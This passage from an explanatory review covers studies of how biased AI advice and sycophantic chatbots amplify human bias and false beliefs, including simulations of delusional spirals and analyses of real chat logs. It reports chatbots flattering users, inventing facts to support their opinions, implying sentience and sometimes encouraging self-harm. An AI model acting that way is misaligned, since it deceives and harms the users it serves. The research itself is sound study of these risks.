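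These figures give a rough loop multiplier. Here α is 5 and *k* is 0.75. Practice had already removed the rest of people's own bias, which amounts to a *c* of 0.25, so *m* is 1 + 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. The bias grew by about that factor, from 3 points among the people who trained the network to 11 among the people it advised.

### Why noisy answers make a biased machine

The network exaggerated so much because the answers it learned from were noisy as well as biased. Participants were right about only 63% of the groups. To test this explanation, Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on altered labels. In one version, they switched 3% of the true answers so that 53% of the labels were "sad". In another, they assigned labels at random, again with 53% "sad".

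| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels | Accuracy of the network | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| True answers, 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

When nearly all the labels are correct, the network can predict almost every label from the faces, so favouring the more common answer doesn't improve its accuracy. When the labels are random, the faces don't help, and the network does best by always answering "sad", the slightly more common label, which matches 53% of the labels. People's answers fall between these two cases. Where people find the faces hard to read, the network leans towards the more common answer, like the model that labelled every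 ambiguous healthcare worker a nurse.

So α depends on the data as well as on the network. The same 3-point bias produced an α of 1, 5 or about 17, depending only on how much noise was in the data. Training on people's judgements may therefore do the most damage in tasks where they disagree a lot. As with the dog photographs, accuracy alone would not reveal the damage, because the network trained on people's answers was slightly more accurate than the people, at 66% against 63%. The table implies that people correctly classified roughly 66% of the sad groups and 60% of the happy ones. The network correctly classified 81% of the sad groups and 51% of the happy ones, so it improved overall while doing little better than chance on happy faces.

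### The machine's answers and the word "AI"

People who learned from other people in the same setup did not become more biased. Glickman and Sharot showed 100 of the original participants' answers to a new group, then asked the group to judge faces on their own. They called 55% of the faces sad, not significantly more than the first group's 53%. When their answers served as advice for another 50 people, those people called an average of 51.5% sad, about the same as before, with no upward trend.

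This could be because the human advice was less biased than the network's, or because people give less weight to other people than to an AI. The researchers separated the two explanations by mislabelling the adviser.

| Who gave the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the adviser disagreed | "Sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 61% in the last block |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 55% in the last block |
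| People | AI | 32% | 55% in the last block |
| People | Another person | 11% | 51.5% on average, no trend |

Calling the adviser an AI doubled or tripled the rate at which people switched, regardless of the answers' true source. But among people who believed the adviser was an AI, those who received the network's answers became much more biased, because those answers leaned further towards "sad". In the two-line model, the label changed *k* and the training changed α, and the bias grew most when both were high.

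Deferring to the network was reasonable. People may expect a machine to be better at such a task, and Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from an adviser one believes to be superior. The participants never found out which answers were right, so they could not check whether the network was better than they were.

### The round that nobody ran

The experiment stopped after one pass, without training a second network on the answers of the people the first had biased, so the closed loop is inferred from its separate steps. If the bias grew by a factor of 3.75 again, it would rise from 11 points to 43, and a third round would take it past 50, the highest value possible in this task. The growth would therefore have to slow, but the data don't show where.

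The growth in bias might slow quite early. The network amplified people's bias because their answers were inconsistent. If working with it made them more consistent as well as more biased, a second network would learn from less noisy labels, and α could fall towards 1. The bias would then persist without growing much. If people became more biased but stayed just as inconsistent, α could remain high. Retraining the network on the last block of answers would be an easy way to distinguish these cases.

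Glickman and Sharot say that researchers still need to test how long the learned bias lasts. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the whole chain from people to network to people, although other researchers have since tested parts of it with different tasks.

### Learning from an accurate adviser

The same process can improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. Each person then did 30 trials with each of three simple programs. An accurate program always gave the true percentage, and a biased one overestimated it by about 25 points on average. A noisy program was right on average, but its typical error was as large as the biased program's.

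In each trial, people gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the program before they saw its answer. They couldn't copy that answer, so any change in their estimates had to come from earlier trials. With the biased program, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points (*d* = 0.28). The noisy program had no significant effect on their bias, though it was just as inaccurate as the biased one. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points (*d* = 0.32).

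Both effects were stronger in follow-up studies in which 50 people used a single program for five blocks. The biased program added 5 points of bias and the accurate one removed 3.6 points of error, and both changes grew from block to block. But people moved only a fifth of the way towards the biased program, compared with three quarters in the faces experiment, perhaps because an error of 25 points is easier to notice and discount.

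Participants said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one. But Glickman and Sharot measured the two influences as equal, though to do so they had to put two different quantities, a rise in bias and a fall in error, on a common scale. If people do underestimate how much a biased adviser affects them, asking users whether an AI has influenced them will not detect the problem.

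The accurate program's results are encouraging but incomplete evidence for a correcting loop. The program made participants' estimates more precise, but as a group they had no significant bias beforehand for it to correct.

### After the AI is switched off

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether people keep an AI's bias once the AI is gone, and whether a warning protects them. Participants acted as clinicians and classified invented tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the ten that had one particular mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. The researchers then told participants that the AI was off and gave them 25 more samples.

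In the first of three experiments, some participants read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that such systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but never received AI recommendations. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

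| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | No information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, never had an AI | 4% | 6% |

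The third experiment gives the clearest evidence of learning. The samples were easy, and people without an AI rarely got them wrong, but people who had used the AI without a warning still made four times as many errors after it was off, a statistically significant difference. Vicente and Matute had found the same persistence in 2023. These results are a useful conceptual replication of Glickman and Sharot's claim that people absorb an AI's errors, because the task, the adviser and the laboratory were all different. The bias was already fading after the AI was off, from 35% to 24%, probably because participants could see the cells for themselves. The task took only about 13 minutes, so it doesn't show what people would do a week later.

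The evidence that warnings mitigate the bias is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between people told "20% wrong" and people told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI phase. People told "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those told "80% correct". In the second experiment, the general warning roughly halved errors. The effect was modest in these two experiments, with the groups' instructions explaining about 4% of the variation in errors not explained by other measured factors.

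In the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had an AI, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15% against 24%) was not significant, so it is uncertain whether the warning had any effect.

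Vicente and Matute tested whether people would extend the AI's mistake to cases it had never advised on, using new, ambiguous samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Warnings also had no detectable effect on these samples in the first two experiments. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI leaned towards its mistaken answer on these samples more than people who hadn't.

A general warning may fail because it leaves out the most useful information, namely which cases the AI gets wrong. In the first experiment, the participants who read nothing about accuracy guessed that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and their guess was the closest of the three groups, but they still made the most errors. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong, but apparently they didn't know, or didn't know firmly enough, which samples it was wrong about.

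### Advice for and against a stereotype

Questions about faces and cells have right answers, but many of the biases that worry people about AI concern social groups, where the right answer is less clear and people have held the bias for much longer.

Glickman and Sharot tested whether people pick up the biases of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time at first, and 38% of the time after viewing a series of the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The difference between the groups was moderate (*d* = 0.46),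 and a follow-up experiment reproduced the result.

Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that this task has no definitive right answer, though they argue from employment data that white men are chosen too often. Participants also knew they were seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The experiment tested only pictures that favored the existing stereotype, so it doesn't show how pictures of other people would have affected participants' choices.

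Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested both directions in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of young white men and women they didn't know and chose words to describe their character. Earlier raters had scored each of the 48 available words by how strongly they associated it with men or with women. A participant's bias was the difference between the average scores of the words they chose for men and for women.

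Each participant described 24 people without help and then 24 more with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants always got advice that matched gender stereotypes, while others always got advice that reversed them, recommending typically male words for women and typically female words for men. In the first two experiments, the advice was two highlighted words with no explanation. In the last two, it was a short description that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, wrote using words the researchers supplied.

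Every group was biased towards the stereotype before the advice. Advice that matched the stereotype increased this bias in all four experiments, and advice that reversed the stereotype also reversed the bias, so that people chose more typically male words for women. To compare the two kinds of advice, Allan and colleagues divided the bias in people's choices by the bias in the advice.

| Experiment | Form of the advice | Share of bias passed on, matching advice | Share passed on, reversed advice |
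|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlighted words | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Highlighted words | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5, keeping the exact words where possible | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 4 | GPT-3.5, free wording | 0.51 | 0.40 |

With highlighted words, advice that matched the stereotype spread significantly better. With GPT-3.5's descriptions, the gap was smaller and not significant. Allan and colleagues conclude that people resist advice that challenges a stereotype and that a natural-language explanation helps overcome this resistance.

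Some or all of the gap could come from people's starting biases, however. Suppose the advice has a bias of 100 towards or against the stereotype, and everyone starts with a bias of 14 towards it. Everyone then moves 37.5% of the way to the advice they receive. People with matching advice go from 14 to 46, while those with reversed advice go from 14 to −29 because they first have to cancel their own bias. These results match the shares found in the second experiment, 0.46 and 0.29, even though nobody in the example resists the advice. The people with reversed advice even move further, by 43 points compared with 32. If the real starting bias was less than about a seventh of the advice's bias, some resistance remains to be explained.

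One sign of real resistance is that people accepted advice about men less often when it went against the stereotype, while they accepted advice about women equally often whichever way it pointed. This pattern appeared in all four experiments. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigning have loosened stereotypes of women but not those of men. People's starting points might also contribute, since they would have chosen some of the typically male words for men without any advice, but that alone would not explain why the results for women were different.

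The benefit of explanations is also less certain than it looks. GPT-3.5's descriptions passed on more of the reversed stereotype than highlighted words did (*d* = 0.46) and about the same amount of the matching stereotype. But this comparison is between separate experiments with different participants, who chose three words per face instead of two. The descriptions also gave few reasons and mostly turned the recommended words into sentences about what the person seemed to be like, so people may have responded to the fuller wording rather than to an explanation.

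Reversed advice is the wrong way to remove a bias because it overshoots, like a correction with *g* above 1, and leaves people with the opposite stereotype. Allan and colleagues also tried neutral advice, built from words that raters associated equally with men and women. In the third experiment, it left no detectable bias in people's choices. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 could phrase the neutral words freely. Participants chose those words less often and a significant bias remained, so the correction's success depended on how the model expressed it.

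### Hiring recommendations

An experiment on hiring found that people followed biased AI advice about equally whether it favoured white applicants or applicants from another group. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and then chose three people to interview. Two CVs were from white men and two from men of one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four applicants were about equally qualified. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that applicant had to choose more people from one group than the other.

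Participants made one choice without AI and three with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The severe version recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The moderate version copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred white applicants, or reversed them.

For high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst, people favoured white applicants in 49% of choices made without AI. When the AI was severely biased towards white applicants, they did so 90.4% of the time. When it was severely biased towards non-white applicants, people favoured those applicants 90.7% of the time. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, report that the difference is not significant. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, people followed severe bias about 85% of the time in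 either direction. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. For example, the AI favoured white applicants for high-status jobs 74% of the time, and people did so 75% of the time.

These rates are probably close to the highest an AI could achieve. The qualified applicants were so similar that following the recommendation never meant choosing a worse candidate, and participants had about a minute for each qualified CV. The bias was visible only across many decisions, and each participant saw four scenarios. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and people who check an AI's output every day may behave differently.

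Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening the CVs and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words for high or low status, and employers already use such tests in bias training. Taking it first appeared to raise the selection of applicants who went against the stereotype by about 13%. The overall pattern was significant, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was, so it is best treated as a trend. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes shortly before deciding.

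People who said the AI's recommendations had not been important to them were only partly protected from its bias. Compared with no AI, severe bias in line with the stereotype changed their choices by only 4% on average, while severe bias against the stereotype changed them by 49%. This analysis was exploratory, but Wilson and colleagues plausibly suggest that the difference arose because a familiar bias is easier to spot. They cite a German study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on hiring recommendations once they noticed the bias.

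### Is correction harder than reinforcement?

The experiments disagree about whether people accept correcting advice less readily, but different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. Allan and colleagues' participants began with a stereotype, which the reversed advice first had to undo. The hiring participants began close to an even split, and strong advice moved them equally far in both directions. Both results would occur if people relied equally on welcome and unwelcome advice. The moving-dots experiment also fits this explanation, since the accurate program influenced people about as much as the biased one. Equal reliance does not explain the reluctance to apply typically female words to men, or the exploratory hiring result, which points the other way.

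The advisers in all these studies gave a verdict or a short description and could not reply to an objection, as a chatbot can. Allan and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues also measured choices only while the advice was on the screen, so their results show that people follow advice against a stereotype, but not that they learn from it. Vicente and Matute's design could test this by giving people counter-stereotyped or neutral advice, switching it off, and checking whether their original bias returns. The bias might well return faster than the tissue-sample errors faded, because everyday life keeps reinforcing stereotypes but not mistakes about invented cells.

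Even if people learn corrections as readily as biases, they encounter biases more often. An AI trained on people's answers will tend to share their bias, and if the answers are noisy, it will exaggerate that bias. Glickman and Sharot's network did this without anyone intending it. To get an almost unbiased network, with 96% accuracy, they had to replace people's answers with the true ones, which they knew because they had assembled the groups of faces themselves. Nobody has true answers for a stranger's character or for which of four equally qualified applicants deserves an interview, so a developer who wants to correct people's judgement on such questions must first decide what counts as correct.

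## How can talking to a chatbot strengthen or weaken a false belief?

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief within a single conversation, without any retraining. A user mentions a suspicion, the model agrees, and the user restates it more confidently. The model then generates its next reply from a transcript that contains all three messages.

A chatbot's advice often depends on what the person already thinks, unlike the advice in the earlier experiments on faces and hiring. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. Either question is likely to get an encouraging answer, so two users with opposite hunches can both have them confirmed. Training on users' approval is one reason models behave this way, but the feedback loop works the same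 whatever the cause.

### A rational user can still spiral

It is tempting to blame the user for being gullible. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, test this by simulating a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but wrongly assumes that the chatbot picks its evidence impartially. The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. In the simulation they are safe. Each round has four steps:

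1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time, and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The bot looks up two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines.
3. With probability π, the bot replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
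4. The user updates their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

In this model, the bot supports whatever view the user voices, without promoting one of its own. It will support a user's claim that vaccines are dangerous, then support the opposite view a minute later if the user switches.

Suppose the user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that vaccines are dangerous. A given fact would point towards danger 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous, and 40% of the time if they were safe. A reply that reports a fact pointing towards danger is therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so the user multiplies the odds by 1.5. This takes the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or 60%. A second such reply takes them to 2.25:1, or 69%. The user passes 99% once the replies supporting the false belief outnumber those against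 it by 12.

The arithmetic is right, but the factor of 1.5 is wrong. If the bot would have supported the user's worry whether or not it was true, its reply is equally likely in both cases, so the user should multiply the odds by 1 and stay at 50%.

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as a user reaching at least 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial bot (π = 0), spirals were very rare and occurred only when the true facts happened to be misleading. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half the users spiralled and the other half became just as sure of the truth, though neither group had learned anything about vaccines. Where a user ends up at π = 1 depends largely on chance early in the conversation. A user who happens to voice the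 false opinion first has about a 74% chance of becoming certain of it.

A bot that made up facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer at every level above zero. Its made-up facts didn't depend on the opinion in the user's last message, so they were no more likely to support an early error than any other error.

Batista and Griffiths analyse a similar model, in which the chatbot draws examples from whatever hypothesis the user names. They prove that the average belief across many such users stays the same however long the conversations last, although each user grows more certain. A survey of average opinion could therefore miss this growing certainty entirely.

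### True statements and warnings

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, limiting a sycophantic bot to true facts reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the bot still chose the fact that best supported the user. A user who is nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous voices that opinion almost every time. An impartial bot gives this user a misleading fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot with two true facts to choose from can find a misleading one 64% of the time, because it fails only when both facts point the other way (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%). Most of the true facts this user hears therefore support the error.

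Most of the simulated rates appear only in a graph, but the model's settings are simple enough that we can work out the rates for a conversation of unlimited length. The rates over 100 rounds cannot be higher than these, and some are lower because a spiral takes time to develop.

| Share of sycophantic replies (π) | Users who spiral if the bot can make things up | Users who spiral if the bot reports only true facts |
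|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a second user who knew the bot's strategy except for the value of π, which the user had to estimate from the conversation. Spirals became much rarer. But with a bot that could make things up, they still occurred significantly more often than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the bot flattered the user so constantly that the user noticed and discounted it. A bot that is only sometimes sycophantic is harder to discount, because a run of agreement could also mean that the user is right.

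For warned users, the truthful bot was more dangerous than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces of sycophancy. Warning users and keeping the bot truthful each help, and using both is better than using neither, but the risk still rises with π.

Real users have also continued to spiral into false beliefs despite suspecting the chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe after weeks of chatbot use that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues cite transcripts in which both men came to suspect the chatbot of flattering them but carried on. Like the people Vicente and Matute warned in general terms about an AI's errors, they may have known that some replies were unreliable without knowing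 which.

### How realistic is the model?

The simulated users get all their evidence from the bot, so their independent correction *c* in the earlier section's two-line model is zero. Without outside evidence, a bot that can make things up tends to push a convinced user further into error whenever π is above 1/6. If the user also sees one impartial fact from elsewhere for every reply, the threshold rises to 1/3, and with two such facts it rises to 1/2. Friends, doctors and newspapers could therefore stop many of these spirals, provided the user still consults these sources and the bot has not influenced them.

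The right value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50–70% for leading models, based on 2025 tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that the models in those tests behaved sycophantically in 58% of cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15%. The lower figure may be more relevant to false beliefs.

The assumption that people treat selected examples as fair evidence is easier to test. Batista and Griffiths tested it on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them a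 new example after each of the first two rounds.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the user's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A user who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8, 10, 12 from the chatbot that confirmed hypotheses. Those numbers also fit the real rule, so the user gets a true example but learns nothing from it. The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the confirming one. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise the user's thinking but not told which examples to give, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

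The results fit the theory well, although confidence rose only slightly with the ordinary chatbot. The contrast was large mainly because random examples greatly reduced people's confidence in rules that were mostly wrong. Even with random examples, about 70% of people failed to find the rule. More people in that group left before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% with the confirming chatbot), which could have distorted the comparison. People also have little at stake in a number puzzle, whereas beliefs about politics or their own lives may be harder to shift, or people may defend them more actively.

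### What happened in delusional conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines how severe cases unfold in the chat histories of 19 people, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants responded to a survey about psychological harm from chatbots. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Where the model was known, most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

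The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a romantic declaration or a claim that the chatbot is conscious. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then applied the codes to every message. In a check of 560 items, its labels matched the majority label from human raters 78% of the time. Agreement was much lower for some codes, and it was close to zero, after correcting for chance, on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

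About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved AI sentience. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

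Conversations went on more than twice as long after messages with romantic content. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become affectionate. One user had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality and pasted it into many new conversations, so a loop that would have ended with one conversation could start again in the next.

The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others. Moore and colleagues checked by hand 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. For violent thoughts, they report the share of encouraging responses as 33% in some parts of the paper and 17% in another.

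These figures can't be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are. The participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study also has no comparison group of ordinary users. The researchers labelled well over half of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but their definition includes summarising what the user just said, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations.

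#### Who influences whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of the same 19 people's chat logs to examine whether the chatbots drove the delusions or merely echoed them. In the model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and this influence fades with each turn. The model estimates the influence separately for four routes: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages.

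| Route | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply but had almost no effect after a few turns. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence alone multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven.

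This is plausible because a chatbot's own past replies make up much of the text it continues. Developers often check whether a model gives a bad answer to a delusional user, but Mehta and colleagues argue that they should also check whether it can recover after giving one.

A model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse. That supports a two-way loop but doesn't prove one. The analysis shows that one side's messages help predict the other's, and something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could affect both. The Gemini model was also given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike than the messages were. An experiment that manipulated the chatbot's behaviour would settle this, but deliberately prolonging people's delusions would be unethical.

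*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that in delusional conversations, models that had accepted the user's premises for many turns in a row intervened less for the user's safety (*r* = −0.44). In conversations about distress without delusion, the relationship was weakly positive (*r* = 0.26), so going along with someone's account may be harmless when the account is sound. When open-source models offered emotional support in delusional conversations, 73–81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with fewer than 5% for the two proprietary models.

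### Arguments with friends and opinions about politics

Sycophancy also affects people who have no delusions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what users had done. Across requests for advice, the models approved 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51%.

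Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects of sycophantic replies. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effect on this willingness was two to three times as large in the imagined disputes, where participants had less to lose by changing their minds.

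Participants also wrote a letter to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of letters written after the disapproving replies contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after the sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

These differences don't show how much of the change came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So some of the gap could come from the critical version making people more apologetic. We also don't know who was right in the 800 real conflicts. A person who had been apologising too readily might have benefited from hearing they had done nothing wrong.

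Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not change its effect on their judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment on faces, by contrast, people followed an adviser more readily if they thought it was an AI. People may believe that machines are better than humans at reading faces quickly but not at settling quarrels, and still be glad to hear that they were right, whether from a person or a machine.

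The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to people's stated intentions. Participants were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions, but the researchers didn't observe whether they did. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 981 people in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Because participants chose how long to spend, the trial can't show which came first. If heavy use replaces time with other people, it also removes some of the outside evidence that could interrupt a spiral.

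Political opinions respond in a similar way. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. The first concerned gun control, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Some participants talked to a chatbot told to affirm their views, some talked to one told to question them, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones made them less so.

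In the third experiment, some chatbots presented facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. This is consistent with the number puzzle, where the examples mattered more than the praise, and with the simulated bot that misled people using only true statements. Removing validation from a chatbot would make it less pleasant but might not make it much less misleading.

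### When conversation corrects a belief

The same ability to tailor an argument can weaken a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, then argued against those reasons with specific evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later.

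The model adapted its replies to each person, as a sycophantic chatbot does. What the user said determined which claims it addressed but did not change its conclusion. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the user's opinion determines which way the evidence points.

The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory. Such a conversation corrects errors only if whoever writes the instructions is right, and the same method could presumably talk people out of a true belief. The result also may not extend to people with delusions. Three rounds with a volunteer are very different from months of intimate conversation, and Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that directly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Their own analysis covers what happens when a chatbot endorses a delusion, but not what happens when it refuses to endorse one or tries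 to correct it.

Disagreement by itself is a poor substitute for evidence. Rathje and colleagues' questioning chatbots made people less certain, but a chatbot that questions everything would also make people less certain when they are right. A contrarian chatbot still chooses evidence based on the user's opinion, because it looks for evidence against it. In the number puzzle, 14% of people found the rule when the examples were chosen to disprove their hypothesis, compared with 30% when the examples were chosen without regard to it.

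A fairly simple way to tell whether a chatbot is correcting errors or amplifying them is to compare its answers to two users who ask the same factual question, one leaning towards yes and the other towards no. A chatbot that corrects errors may explain things differently to each user, but it should give both the same overall picture of the evidence. If it mostly gives each user support for their own side, it is amplifying their initial leanings, and checking each statement for accuracy will not reveal this.

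Users have trouble noticing the difference. In work by Rathje and colleagues, participants tended to see the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. In work by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and often described the model as "objective" or "fair". A developer who used such ratings to choose between two versions of a chatbot would probably release the more sycophantic one.

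## What happens when an AI is trained on the reactions of the people it influences?

Developers use people's reactions both to choose between models and to train them. This training reinforces whatever made people react well, which may be a better answer or a change in what people will accept.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up, or from a user's behaviour, such as keeping a line of code that the model wrote. Because most users rarely rate anything, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react, and use its predictions as the score.

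Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering also applies to rewards. Suppose a news app's reward is the share of recommended articles that people click. That share could rise from 10% to 12% because the app predicts its readers' interests more accurately, because its recommendations make readers more interested in the kind of article it already picks well, or because readers with unusual interests stop using the app.

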